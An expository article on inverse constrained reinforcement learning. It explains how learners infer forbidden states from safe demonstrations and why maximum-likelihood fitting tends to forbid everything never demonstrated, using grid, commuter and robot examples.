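# Forbidding Everything Never Demonstrated, or Inferring the Smallest Constraint: Two Rules for Learning What an Agent Must Avoid

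## What safe demonstrations reveal about a hidden constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program analyzes recordings of an agent behaving safely to infer what that agent was avoiding. The recorded agent, called the demonstrator or expert, may be a human driver or another program.

The field exists because rules of safe conduct are often hard to write down. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who asks a friend to make toast and would be surprised to find broken plates afterwards, although nobody mentioned plates. A household robot needs the same rule, but its owner may well forget to state it because a human helper would take it for granted. The robot could instead learn the rule from recordings of people making toast without breaking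 plates.

However, such recordings show where the demonstrator went and carry no labels for the places where the demonstrator did not go. Some of those places are dangerous, while others were just of no use that day. Every method in the field needs a way to treat these unlabeled places.

### States, rewards and constraints

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a total numerical score. A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking or turning left, and the *dynamics* of the environment determine which state follows. A sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. The *reward* is the score for each step, and the total usually includes a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes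 each action in each state.

A constraint limits which policies the agent may use. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common ways of writing one, but a single distinction will do here. A *hard constraint* is a set of states, or of state-action pairs, that the agent must never enter. A *cost limit* attaches a cost c to each step and caps the expected total:

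maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

Here r is the reward, E is the average over chance events, and ε is the budget. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero turns the cost limit into a hard constraint. With a positive budget, the agent may sometimes enter a very costly state if the chance of getting there is small enough. A delivery firm might accept a budget for tyre wear, but not for hitting pedestrians. Hard constraints are also harder to enforce, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out, because the agent has to stay within bounds at every step, whatever chance events occur.

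A ban on a state carries over to new tasks in a way that a penalty subtracted from the reward may not. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small example. The shortest route to a goal runs through a certain state and earns 10, the next shortest avoids that state and earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the longer one. A learner could explain this choice by a ban on the state or by a penalty of, say, 1.5 for entering it. If the detour earns only 8 in a new task, the penalised short route is still worth 8.5, so an agent that learned the penalty enters the state, while an agent that learned the ban avoids it.

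### The inverse problem

Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning takes a reward and a constraint and looks for a good policy. ICRL instead takes the reward and a set of demonstrations and tries to recover the constraint. It assumes that the demonstrator obeyed the unknown constraint and earned about as much reward as that constraint allowed.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from a nominal model, a generic description of the task without its special restrictions. The reward in this model, such as "minimise time to the goal", is the nominal reward. In the paper's example, the generic car can reach 500 km/h and accelerate at 12 m/s². A particular car may face a speed limit of 100 km/h and have an engine that manages only 4 m/s². Its recorded trips will never exceed either figure, and the learner must infer both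 limits from them.

A driver who takes the long way round may be avoiding a hazard or may like the view, and many pairings of reward and constraint would produce the same trip. Assuming that the learner knows the reward removes this ambiguity, but it is a strong assumption to make about real people. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls it restrictive and tries to learn each demonstrator's preferences together with the constraint that all the demonstrators share. Most of the field still assumes the reward is known.

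Even then the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not single out one answer. Liu and colleagues draw one demonstrated path and three different forbidden regions, each of which validly explains it. The forbidden cells in the central row account for the path's detour. Forbidden cells in the top and bottom rows have little effect on what the demonstrator would do, so the path gives no reason to include or exclude them. Kim and colleagues note that if two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, there is no clear way to choose between them.

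Infinitely many candidate constraints can fit the demonstrations. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, therefore compute the whole family of them where possible. A state is guaranteed safe if every constraint in the family permits it, guaranteed unsafe if every one forbids it, and possibly unsafe otherwise. A cautious planner would keep to the guaranteed-safe states, but these may form a tiny region or several disconnected ones, leaving no permitted route to the goal. The paper's example is a robot arm in a cluttered home, where the demonstrations would have to brush up against every obstacle before a new movement could be guaranteed safe.

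### Demonstrated, avoided and unneeded states

Suppose a driver commutes between home and an office, and none of the trips recorded over a year uses a certain side road. If that road would have cut ten minutes off the journey, a closed bridge along it starts to look likely. If it leads to a farm on the far side of town, we would expect the driver not to use it, and the bridge may be open. The record is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a map and the knowledge that this driver wants to get to work quickly.

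States fall into three kinds. *Demonstrated* states appear in the recordings, and they are safe if the demonstrator obeyed a hard constraint. *Avoided* states do not appear, although the demonstrator would have earned more reward by entering them, so their absence is indirect evidence of danger. *Unneeded* states do not appear either, but the demonstrator would not have earned more reward by entering them, so their absence is almost no evidence of danger.

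Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a formal version of this sorting for state-action pairs. They use the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more total reward an agent would get by taking that action once and then following the expert than by following the expert throughout. Actions that the expert takes are "expert consistent". An action that the expert never takes despite a positive advantage is "constraint violating", and any acceptable cost function must assign it a higher cost than the expert's own behaviour. An action that the expert never takes and whose advantage is zero or negative is "non-critical", and the cost function assigns it no extra cost.

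Non-critical actions carry no cost because Yue and colleagues define their task as finding the minimal set of costs that explains the expert, not because the data show those actions are safe. The paper's informal discussion treats an untaken route with exactly the expert's reward as a violation, while its formal lemma classifies an action with zero advantage as non-critical. Treating ties as violations makes sense only if the demonstrator would use every equally good route that was open, and many commuters pick one of two equal roads and stick to it for years.

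The line between avoided and unneeded is really one of degree, and Bayes' rule shows how steep the slope is. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) asks how likely an unconstrained agent would be to miss a suspected state by coincidence. Call that probability q for a single trip, and let p be the learner's initial belief that the state is off limits. After N independent trips that all miss it, the belief becomes

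p / (p + (1 − p) qᴺ)

Suppose p is 10%. If an unconstrained driver would skip the side road on half of all trips, ten trips without it raise the belief to about 99%. If an unconstrained driver would skip it on 99 trips in 100, the same ten trips raise the belief to only about 11%. If no unconstrained driver on this commute would ever use the road, q is 1 and the belief stays at 10% even after a thousand trips.

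A learner cannot ignore states outside the demonstrations, because its own small errors or a new task may well lead it into them. For this reason, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) makes safe behavior in those states an explicit aim.

### What a better route proves

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's objective, the dynamics, the control limits, and the start and goal of each task. They also assume that each demonstration is the best safe choice. The learner searches for trajectories that have the same start and goal, obey the dynamics and control limits, and score better than the demonstration. If one of these also satisfied the unknown constraint, the demonstration would not have been the best safe choice. Every better trajectory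 must therefore enter at least one forbidden state. This gives the learner examples of unsafe behaviour without anyone having to behave unsafely.

The method randomly samples paths that are better than the demonstrated ones. It then looks for a forbidden set by dividing the space into cells and marking each as safe or unsafe, so that no demonstrated path contains an unsafe cell and every sampled better path contains at least one.

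The inference is weak because it shows only that at least one cell on a better path is forbidden. If the path crosses three cells of unknown status, there are eight ways to mark them as safe or forbidden, and the inference rules out only the one in which all three are safe. If the path crosses a single unknown cell, that cell must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of a demonstration fixed and vary only a short stretch, so that as few cells as possible are suspect.

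They measured the gain on a five-by-five grid, where the demonstrator takes the shortest path from a start to a goal while avoiding a hidden U-shaped region. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, about 33.6 million. The table shows how many remain consistent with the evidence.

| Demonstrations seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe paths only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
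| Safe paths and generated unsafe paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the safe paths alone leave 256 (2⁸) candidate constraints, because eight cells remain that no demonstration has touched, and each could be safe or forbidden. The generated unsafe paths cut the candidates to 3. They show that six of the eight cells are forbidden and that at least one of the other two is. No further demonstration of this kind can show which one, or whether both are, because no task on this grid has a shorter path that passes through only one of them.

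This is an impressive reduction, but the grid makes it easy. At most one of the eight undemonstrated cells can be safe, whereas a realistic map has far more places like the farm roads, which are safe but not demonstrated. The constraint that forbids all eight cells is also among the three survivors. It has to be, because forbidding an extra undemonstrated cell never conflicts with a demonstration and never leaves a better path without a forbidden cell. Better paths can therefore show that a state is dangerous, but never that one is safe.

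Safe demonstrations are limited in what they can show even about danger. Chou and colleagues prove that a learner can identify with certainty only the outer shell of a forbidden region, which is as thick as the longest single step the agent can take. Any trajectory that reaches the deep interior has to cross the shell first, so the shell alone could always explain why that trajectory is forbidden. Where the demonstrator already travelled in a straight line, no shorter path exists, so a learner that knows only about path length learns nothing about the ground on either side.

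The demonstrator also has to be close to optimal. If a demonstration may be up to 10% longer than the best safe path, a slightly shorter alternative may also be safe. For human steering in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated an alternative as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the human path's cost. They reduced the probability that it was unsafe steadily to zero as its cost rose from 90% to 100%.

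A subtler ambiguity concerns states that are harmless in themselves but make harm unavoidable. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver crossing a forest. The true constraint is "do not hit a tree", but a careful driver also avoids any state from which a crash is unavoidable, such as heading for a trunk at full speed with too little room to brake. The paper proves that the best policies are the same whether the driver must avoid only the trees or this larger set of states, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the two constraints. The difference matters when the learner changes vehicles, because the larger set depends on the brakes, while "do not hit a tree" applies to any vehicle.

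Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply the better-trajectory inference where the dynamics are unknown. Their method learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations, then perturbs the expert's actions over a short window. It keeps the variants predicted to earn more reward than the expert, including the estimated value of the state where each variant ends. They prove that a variant that actually earns more than an optimal expert must break the constraint at some step. In training, though, they push the average over the whole variant towards "forbidden", even though the proof shows only that at least one step is forbidden. They justify this empirically, since a large share of the states along such variants were forbidden in their tests.

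On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden region averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. The main rival method, ICSDICE, reached 0.425, although it received extra recordings that could include violations.

### Two rules for what nobody demonstrated

None of this settles whether the farm road is forbidden, and two rules give opposite answers. The *demonstrated-only rule* forbids every state or action outside the demonstrations. The *smallest-constraint rule* forbids only what is needed to explain why the demonstrators gave up reward.

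Both rules permit what the demonstrator did, and both would forbid the short cut that the driver passed up every morning. They can differ over avoided states when more than one state could explain the detour. In the five-by-five grid, the demonstrated-only rule forbids both of the last two cells, while the smallest-constraint rule forbids only one and needs some way to choose which. But the rules disagree mainly over unneeded states. The demonstrated-only rule forbids the road to the farm, while the smallest-constraint rule permits it, although the demonstrations provide no evidence about the bridge.

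Methods do not always follow the rule their designers intended. Kim and colleagues observe that constraint learning tends to drift towards forbidding everything the expert did not do, partly for statistical reasons. To counter this, they use demonstrations of many different tasks. In the commuter's case, a new job near the farm would help, because the driver would then either start using the side road or go noticeably out of the way to avoid it.

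## Why the best statistical fit forbids everything undemonstrated

The five-by-five grid left three forbidden sets that explained the demonstrations equally well. Chou and colleagues let the user rank such sets with a scoring function, for instance one that prefers smooth shapes. Scobee and Sastry objected that this leaves open which scoring function to use. They proposed maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model to data, which here means choosing the constraint under which the recorded demonstrations would have been most probable. This method favours large forbidden sets and, unless something else limits it, leads to the demonstrated-only rule.

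### How probable each trajectory is

To say how probable a demonstration was, a learner needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. In this model the agent favours trajectories with high reward but sometimes takes worse ones. If C is the forbidden set and R(ξ) is the total reward of a trajectory ξ, then

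P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ stays out of C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that stay out of C, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable, so the scale of the rewards matters. Multiplying them all by a large number makes the agent a nearly perfect optimiser, and multiplying them by a number close to zero makes it act almost at random. The formula is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that each action has a single possible result.

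### Why another ban never hurts the fit

For N independent demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_N, the probabilities multiply:

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

This holds if C permits every demonstration. If C forbids even one of them, the probability is zero.

The learner knows the reward and cannot change the recordings, so the top of the fraction is the same for every candidate constraint. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* points out that the candidates that permit the demonstrations differ only in Z(C), and the one with the smallest Z(C) fits best. Z(C) is a sum of positive terms, one for each permitted trajectory. Forbidding another state-action pair can remove terms from this sum but never add any, so a new ban that still permits the demonstrations either improves the fit or leaves it unchanged.

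Suppose the learner may forbid any set of state-action pairs. It can keep adding bans until the next one would rule out a demonstration. Scobee and Sastry conclude that the best solution is always the most restrictive one, which forbids every pair absent from the demonstrations. They call this the trivial solution.

Smaller sets can tie with the full ban. Forbidding a bridge closes a road to through traffic just as forbidding every metre of the road does, so both bans give the same Z(C). A set that ties with the full ban allows only those undemonstrated pairs that no permitted trajectory could use. These pairs don't affect the recorded task, but they may matter in a new task that starts somewhere else. The full ban also doesn't always confine the agent to exact replay. If two recorded trips cross at a junction, the agent may begin on one and finish on the other.

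The result depends on the noise in the model. The maximum-entropy model gives every permitted trajectory some probability, so forbidding one that was never demonstrated slightly raises the probability of the demonstrated ones. A perfect optimiser would never take a trajectory worse than its best permitted one, so forbidding the worse trajectory would not change the probability of anything it did.

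### Four routes to work

A hypothetical commuter loses one point of reward for every ten minutes of travel. Route A takes 10 minutes, B takes 20, C takes 30 and D takes 60, so their rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −6. Closed bridges block A and D, while C is open. All four recorded trips use B. In the terms of the previous section, A is an avoided route, while C and D are both unneeded, though only C is safe.

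The exponentials of the four rewards are 0.368, 0.135, 0.050 and 0.002, which sum to 0.555. With no ban, the probability of B is 0.135 / 0.555, or 0.244, and the model predicts A on two trips out of three. The table shows what happens as the learner adds bans. The last column gives the gain per demonstration in log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability.

| Forbidden routes | Z(C) | Probability of B | Gain from the latest ban |
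|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.555 | 0.244 | – |
| A | 0.188 | 0.721 | 1.09 |
| A and C | 0.138 | 0.982 | 0.31 |
| A, C and D | 0.135 | 1 | 0.02 |

The full ban fits perfectly but wrongly forbids C. Banning A alone leaves D open. The true constraint, which forbids A and D, gives B a probability of 0.731. It therefore fits worse than the ban on A and C, which wrongly forbids C and wrongly allows D.

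This happens because C is more tempting than D. Forbidding a route that the model predicts with probability p raises the log-likelihood by −ln(1 − p) per demonstration, whether or not a bridge is closed. Once A is ruled out, the model predicts C on 27% of trips and D on about 1%, so forbidding C raises the log-likelihood far more.

Part of the problem comes from choosing a single constraint. Scobee and Sastry assume that every possible constraint is equally plausible at the start. Here there are eight, since each of A, C and D may be open or forbidden, and each of these routes starts with a 50% chance of being forbidden. After four trips on B, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 40% to the ban on all three and 37% to the ban on A and C. Summing the probabilities of all the constraints that include a given route gives a 99% chance that A is forbidden, 77% for C and 52% for D. The four trips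 provide almost no evidence about D, yet a learner that keeps only the best-fitting constraint forbids D as firmly as A.

### What more demonstrations change

More data help with C. If C is open and the driver behaves as the model assumes, each trip has a 73% chance of not using it. The chance that no trip uses C is 29% after four trips and 4% after ten. Once a recorded trip takes C, every constraint that forbids it has a likelihood of zero, and the best fit becomes the true constraint.

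Less attractive safe routes take much longer to appear. If D's bridge were open, the driver would use it on about one trip in 76, and we would need about 225 trips for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a safe route that takes two hours, we would need about 90,000 trips.

Even these figures assume that real drivers vary their routes as randomly as the model does. A commuter who settled on B years ago and never varies will not reveal C, however many trips we observe. A demonstrator who is better at the task also reveals less. Doubling all the rewards makes the driver more sensitive to time and raises the chance that ten trips never include C from 0.04 to 0.28.

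Forbidding every undemonstrated state is correct in an ideal case. Qadri and colleagues consider a learner that has the exact visiting frequencies of an expert who follows the noisy model, as if it had watched forever. They prove that one round of constraint learning then recovers exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable. Such an expert at least occasionally visits every state it can visit safely, so any state missing from the record is unsafe. With a finite record, the missing states also include safe ones that the expert had not yet visited.

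In simulations on a nine-by-nine grid, Scobee and Sastry gave their algorithm fewer than ten demonstrations and let it accept bans that barely improved the fit. The predicted behaviour matched the demonstrations very closely, but a large share of the bans were false. A close match therefore doesn't show that a learned constraint is right. More demonstrations reduced the share of false bans.

### Risk limits and neural networks

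Environments that involve chance need a different formula, because their trajectories depend on luck as well as choice. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) gives one in which each choice depends only on what the agent has seen so far. Its constraints set a maximum probability of moving into each dangerous state on a single step, where 0 is an outright ban and 1 is no restriction.

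They prove that tightening one of these limits never makes the demonstrations less probable, as long as it does not rule any of them out. They therefore advise choosing the lowest limit that the demonstrations permit, subject to a floor that leaves every state at least one legal action. Suppose the riskiest demonstrated move had a 10% chance of sliding into a ditch. Unless the floor is higher, the best fit sets the limit at 10%, even if the demonstrator would have accepted 25%.

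McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where one move in ten slips in a random direction. The first three bans raised the likelihood greatly, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth ban was still correct, but the sixth was wrong and fell on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The method missed true constraints outside that area.

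When states are continuous, such as camera images or joint angles, a learner cannot list them and typically trains a neural network instead. The network scores each step from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be safe, and the product of the scores along a trajectory replaces the yes-or-no test of whether the trajectory is allowed. Training raises the scores of steps in the demonstrations and lowers those of steps the learner's own policy takes. Liu and colleagues note that forbidding every state outside the demonstrations is a trivial solution here too.

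Multiplying the scores also makes the test very strict. Fifty steps that each score 0.95 give a product of only 0.08, and a single unfamiliar step with a score near zero makes the whole trajectory fail. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* warns that this can make an agent very conservative. It also describes the opposite failure, in which the network is uncertain and gives scores near 0.5, so a large enough reward can still lead the agent to take an unsafe path.

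### The same collapse in a game

The collapse does not require anyone to write down a likelihood. Kim and colleagues treat constraint learning as a game between two players, both of them parts of the learning program. The policy player looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The constraint player then chooses a cost function c to make the following difference as large as possible, averaged over the policies tried so far:

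J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

J(π, c) is the expected total cost of the learner's policy π, and J(π_E, c) is the expected total cost of the expert's policy. The constraint player therefore looks for costs that the learner incurs and the expert doesn't. The two players take turns until the learner does as well as the expert and is about as safe.

In the commuter's case, suppose the constraint player gives each route a penalty between 0 and 1. With no constraint, a learner that maximizes only reward always takes A. The expert never takes A, so a penalty on A affects only the learner, and the constraint player forbids it. Neither the learner nor the expert uses C or D, so penalizing those routes makes no difference. In the next round the learner moves to B, and the game can stop with only A forbidden, as the smallest-constraint rule would have it.

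Designers often add an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. With the same amount of randomness as in the likelihood model, the learner would start by taking A on 66% of trips, B on 24%, C on 9% and D on 0.4%. The expert still takes only B, so a penalty on A, C or D now affects only the learner, and the constraint player does best by forbidding all three in the first round. More generally, Kim and colleagues state that if the learner can represent any policy and receives an entropy bonus, it visits every reachable state with some probability, so the constraint player has an incentive to forbid every state that the expert did not visit.

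Nothing in the game discourages banning everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, their method finds a constraint under which the learner earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. A full ban meets that standard because it still permits everything the expert did. The ban causes problems when the reward changes, for instance when the commuter takes a new job on route C and the learner refuses to drive there. Testing the learner on its training task would not reveal this.

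### What fit needs beside it

The smallest-constraint rule therefore cannot come from fit alone. To keep the learner from adding bans, researchers have restricted the kinds of constraint it may consider, penalized the size of the forbidden set, and set rules for when to stop.

Restricting the candidate constraints can be powerful. Scobee and Sastry suggest using a library of plausible constraints drawn from knowledge of the system. *ILCL* (2025) admits only constraints that can be written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. In the commuter example, suppose the learner may forbid only whole categories of road, such as bridges, and that A and D cross bridges while B and C do not. Banning bridges then gives exactly the true constraint. But almost all the evidence for the ban comes from A, and the learner applies it to D because D also crosses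 a bridge. It would forbid D just as readily if D's bridge were open.

A restricted list does not remove the bias towards large bans either. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* advises making the candidate regions equal in size, because a larger region can "explain away" more of the demonstrator's lapses and so tends to be chosen for that reason alone.

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each forbidden item, while a stopping rule adds bans one at a time until the gain is too small. For the commuter, both amount to choosing a cut-off among the gains, which are 1.09 for A, 0.31 for C and 0.02 for D. A cut-off between 1.09 and 0.31 forbids only A and wrongly allows D. A cut-off between 0.31 and 0.02 forbids A and C, so it wrongly forbids C and still wrongly allows D. A cut-off below 0.02 forbids all three. No cut-off produces the true constraint,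 because banning C always gains more than banning D.

One natural source for the cut-off is a prior belief about how common closed roads are. If the learner starts out believing each route has a 10% chance of being closed, a ban must raise the total log-likelihood by about 2.2 to be worth adding. After four trips, banning A raises it by 4.3 and banning C by only 1.2, so the learner forbids A and permits C. If C is still missing after eight trips, the gain from banning it reaches 2.5 and the learner forbids it too. With a prior of 1% and the same recordings, the learner would not forbid C until the fifteenth trip.

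## Building a safe set from demonstrated behaviour alone

Maximum likelihood leads to the demonstrated-only rule, but a designer may also choose that rule on purpose. The learner then doesn't need to know the demonstrator's reward or model how the demonstrator makes decisions. It only has to check whether a situation appears in the demonstrations. This check is trivial on a small grid, but for a car or a robot it is hard to define what counts as the same situation.

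### From a list to a measure of similarity

On a grid, the learner only needs a list of the recorded cells. If some moves are dangerous in otherwise safe cells, it needs a list of the recorded pairs of cells and moves instead.

A list of demonstrated states doesn't work as a safe set when states are continuous. A car that once passed the school at 50 km/h may next pass it at 50.0137 km/h, and the recordings almost certainly don't contain that exact number. Forbidding everything not on the list would therefore rule out nearly every state the car can be in. So the learner has to accept states that are similar enough to a recorded one, and the designer has to choose how to measure similarity and where to set the cut-off.

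The simplest measure is distance. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, accept any state within a distance α of the nearest recorded one. They tuned α for each task, from 0.05 for picking up a block to 15 for a reaching arm. The robot can hardly leave the recorded paths if α is too small, but the accepted region covers the obstacles that the demonstrator steered around if α is too large.

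A density model instead estimates how often the demonstrator visits each region, and the learner rejects regions where the estimate is too low. One faulty sensor reading has little effect because it adds little density. But the learner may also reject safe regions that the demonstrator rarely visits. A mountain road that a careful driver used once in a thousand trips has a far lower density than the daily route, though it may be just as safe.

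Classifiers are a third option. A one-class classifier learns a boundary around the recorded states from those states alone. A discriminator, such as the scoring network used with maximum likelihood, learns to tell recorded states from those that the learner's own policy visits. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* uses a discriminator's score to estimate whether a state is safe. It limits the estimated value of low-scoring states by reference to the closest demonstrated state, rather than banning them outright. A discriminator's scores are unreliable for states that neither the demonstrator nor the learner has visited, because its training data includes none of them.

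### How the features decide what counts as new

All these measures depend on how the designer describes a state. Suppose the recordings contain only two driving states: 50 km/h with a gap of 30 metres to the car ahead, and 100 km/h with a gap of 60 metres. The learner has to judge two new states. In the first, the car is travelling at 75 km/h with a gap of 45 metres, which is the same gap relative to speed as in the recordings. In the second, it is tailgating at 100 km/h with a gap of 30 metres. The table gives the distance from each new state to the nearest recorded one.

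| Description of the state | 75 km/h, 45 m gap | 100 km/h, 30 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in km/h and gap in metres | 29.2 | 30.0 |
| Speed in m/s and gap in metres | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Speed in km/h only | 25 | 0 |
| Seconds needed to cover the gap | 0 | 1.08 |

With speed in km/h, tailgating and ordinary driving look about equally unfamiliar. Simply switching the unit to metres per second makes tailgating look more familiar than ordinary driving. A learner that records only speed accepts tailgating at 100 km/h because it has seen that speed before. The time needed to cover the gap to the car ahead clearly separates the two states, but a designer who picks that feature has already supplied much of the constraint.

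Irrelevant features cause the opposite error. If the description includes the outside temperature, an ordinary drive on the first frosty evening of the year counts as never demonstrated.

The *Mahalanobis distance* removes the problem with units. It measures each difference relative to how much the demonstrations vary in that direction, and it accounts for features that rise and fall together. Given many recordings in which the gap grows with speed, it would place the tailgating state far outside the usual pattern. But it treats accidental patterns the same way, so if all the fast trips happened in the morning, fast driving in the afternoon would also count as unusual.

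Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, apply this distance to the features that a robot's control policy has learned. They slightly shift and rotate the recorded positions of a camera-guided arm. For each new position, they check that the goal object would be in view, generate the camera image, and pass it through the policy's vision network. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the resulting features lie from those of the demonstration images. Positions from which the goal is visible and recognisable form the safe set, and a second controller adjusts the policy's actions as little as possible to keep the arm inside it.

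In a simulated lifting task, this raised one policy's success rate from 68% to 99% over 120 trials. Another policy improved from 50% to 79% with a distracting object on the table, and from 60% to 87% on a real arm in an uncluttered setting. These gains are impressive, but they measure only task completion. The features indicate whether the policy can recognise its target, and a policy could recognise a cup while the arm's elbow was about to hit a vase.

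### Keeping a robot inside the set

Checking one state at a time can also reveal a problem too late. A car may be in a familiar position at a familiar speed and still have no action that keeps it on familiar ground a second later. Control engineers handle this with a *control barrier function*, a score that is positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. At every moment, some available action must keep the score from falling too fast as it nears zero. A filter can then pass along any controller's commands, changing them only when they would break this condition.

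Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn such a function from camera images of safe behaviour alone. To stand in for the missing unsafe examples, they train a model of which actions the demonstrator tends to take in each state, sample actions to which the model assigns low probability, and predict where each would lead one step later. Training raises the score on recorded states and lowers it on these predicted ones. The method therefore treats unlikely actions as leading to danger, which is a softer form of the demonstrated-only rule.

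They compared their filter with two simpler ones. One permits only actions the demonstrator was likely to take, and the other permits only actions for which several separately trained models predict similar outcomes. The table gives the share of time spent in collision (for the room, in collision or out of bounds), with each simpler filter at its best setting.

| Simulated task | No filter | Barrier function | Likely actions only | Model agreement |
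|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a room with an obstacle | 46.7% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 42.9% |
| Driving round a corridor | 81.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 78.6% |

The filter for likely actions came fairly close to the barrier function, but it changed the original commands much more. On a measure of that change, it scored 751 in the corridor, compared with 278 for the barrier function. Model agreement barely helped, perhaps because several models can all predict that a car is about to hit a wall.

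Both tasks suit the demonstrated-only rule. In the room, the recordings were 5,000 short runs of random movement, each of which Castañeda and colleagues checked for safety before including it. Random movement isn't directed at a destination, so it doesn't systematically skip safe places. A year of commuting would cover a town much less evenly. A corridor also suits the rule because it has few places that are safe but useless. Castañeda and colleagues note that they have no formal guarantee, since training encourages the barrier conditions only at a limited number of points.

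SAVED takes a looser approach. Its controller plans a short way ahead and requires only that the plan end near the safe set, the states from which the robot has previously completed the task. The robot may leave the familiar region on the way because the user supplies a separate test for whether a state breaks the constraint, so the safe set only has to ensure that the robot can still finish. Every successful attempt adds new states to the set.

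Thananjeyan and colleagues required a surgical robot learning to tie a knot to keep its arm within one centimetre of the demonstrations. Starting from 100 slow demonstrations, the robot practised for about an hour, then tied the knot in 20 out of 20 trials and cut the average length of the motion from 34 time steps to 22. For a repetitive task with a fixed start and goal, a narrow set of permitted states leaves enough room to improve.

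More recent work uses the uncertainty of a model's predictions instead of similarity to the data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of the robot's actions, and treat high uncertainty in its predictions as a sign of a possible hazard. They set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a threshold on held-out examples. Their filter also avoids known failures, and it steers the robot away from uncertain regions early enough that it doesn't get trapped at their edge. They tested the filter in simulation and on a real robot arm.

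A world model can also be confidently wrong, so *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the model's predictions with what the robot observes as it moves. The filter keeps a range of states the robot might be in, sized according to recent prediction errors, and judges safety by the worst state in that range. Its caution therefore depends on the model's current accuracy as well as on its training data.

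### Safe policies instead of safe states

A set of permitted states suits hard constraints but not cost limits. A driver who speeds for a few minutes a day has not shown that speeding all day is acceptable. A cost limit restricts how often something happens, which depends on the whole policy.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which builds a set of safe policies from demonstrators who pursue different goals under the same constraints. The method does not need to be given the goals or the constraints.

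The designer first chooses features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe each step, such as whether the car is speeding. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of these numbers:

f(π) = E[Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)]

Multiplying by 1 − γ turns each total into a share of driving time, with earlier moments counting slightly more. CoCoRL assumes that every hidden cost is a weighted sum of the features. On a finite grid this assumption rules out no possible cost, because the designer can use a separate feature for every state-action pair.

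Suppose Ana speeds 20% of the time and never tailgates, while Ben tailgates 20% of the time and never speeds. Both are safe under some unknown limits. A third driver who tosses a coin before each trip and copies either Ana or Ben will speed 10% of the time and tailgate 10% of the time. Whatever the hidden costs are, this driver's expected cost is the average of Ana's and Ben's, so it must be under the limit if both of theirs are.

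This is why the set of safe policies is *convex*, meaning that any mixture of safe policies is also safe. CoCoRL's safe set is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, which contains every policy π whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ), where no λ is negative and they sum to 1

For Ana and Ben, the hull is the line between (20%, 0%) and (0%, 20%), and a third demonstrator would usually turn it into a triangle. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the hull is safe as long as the demonstrators were safe, even if they were bad at their tasks.

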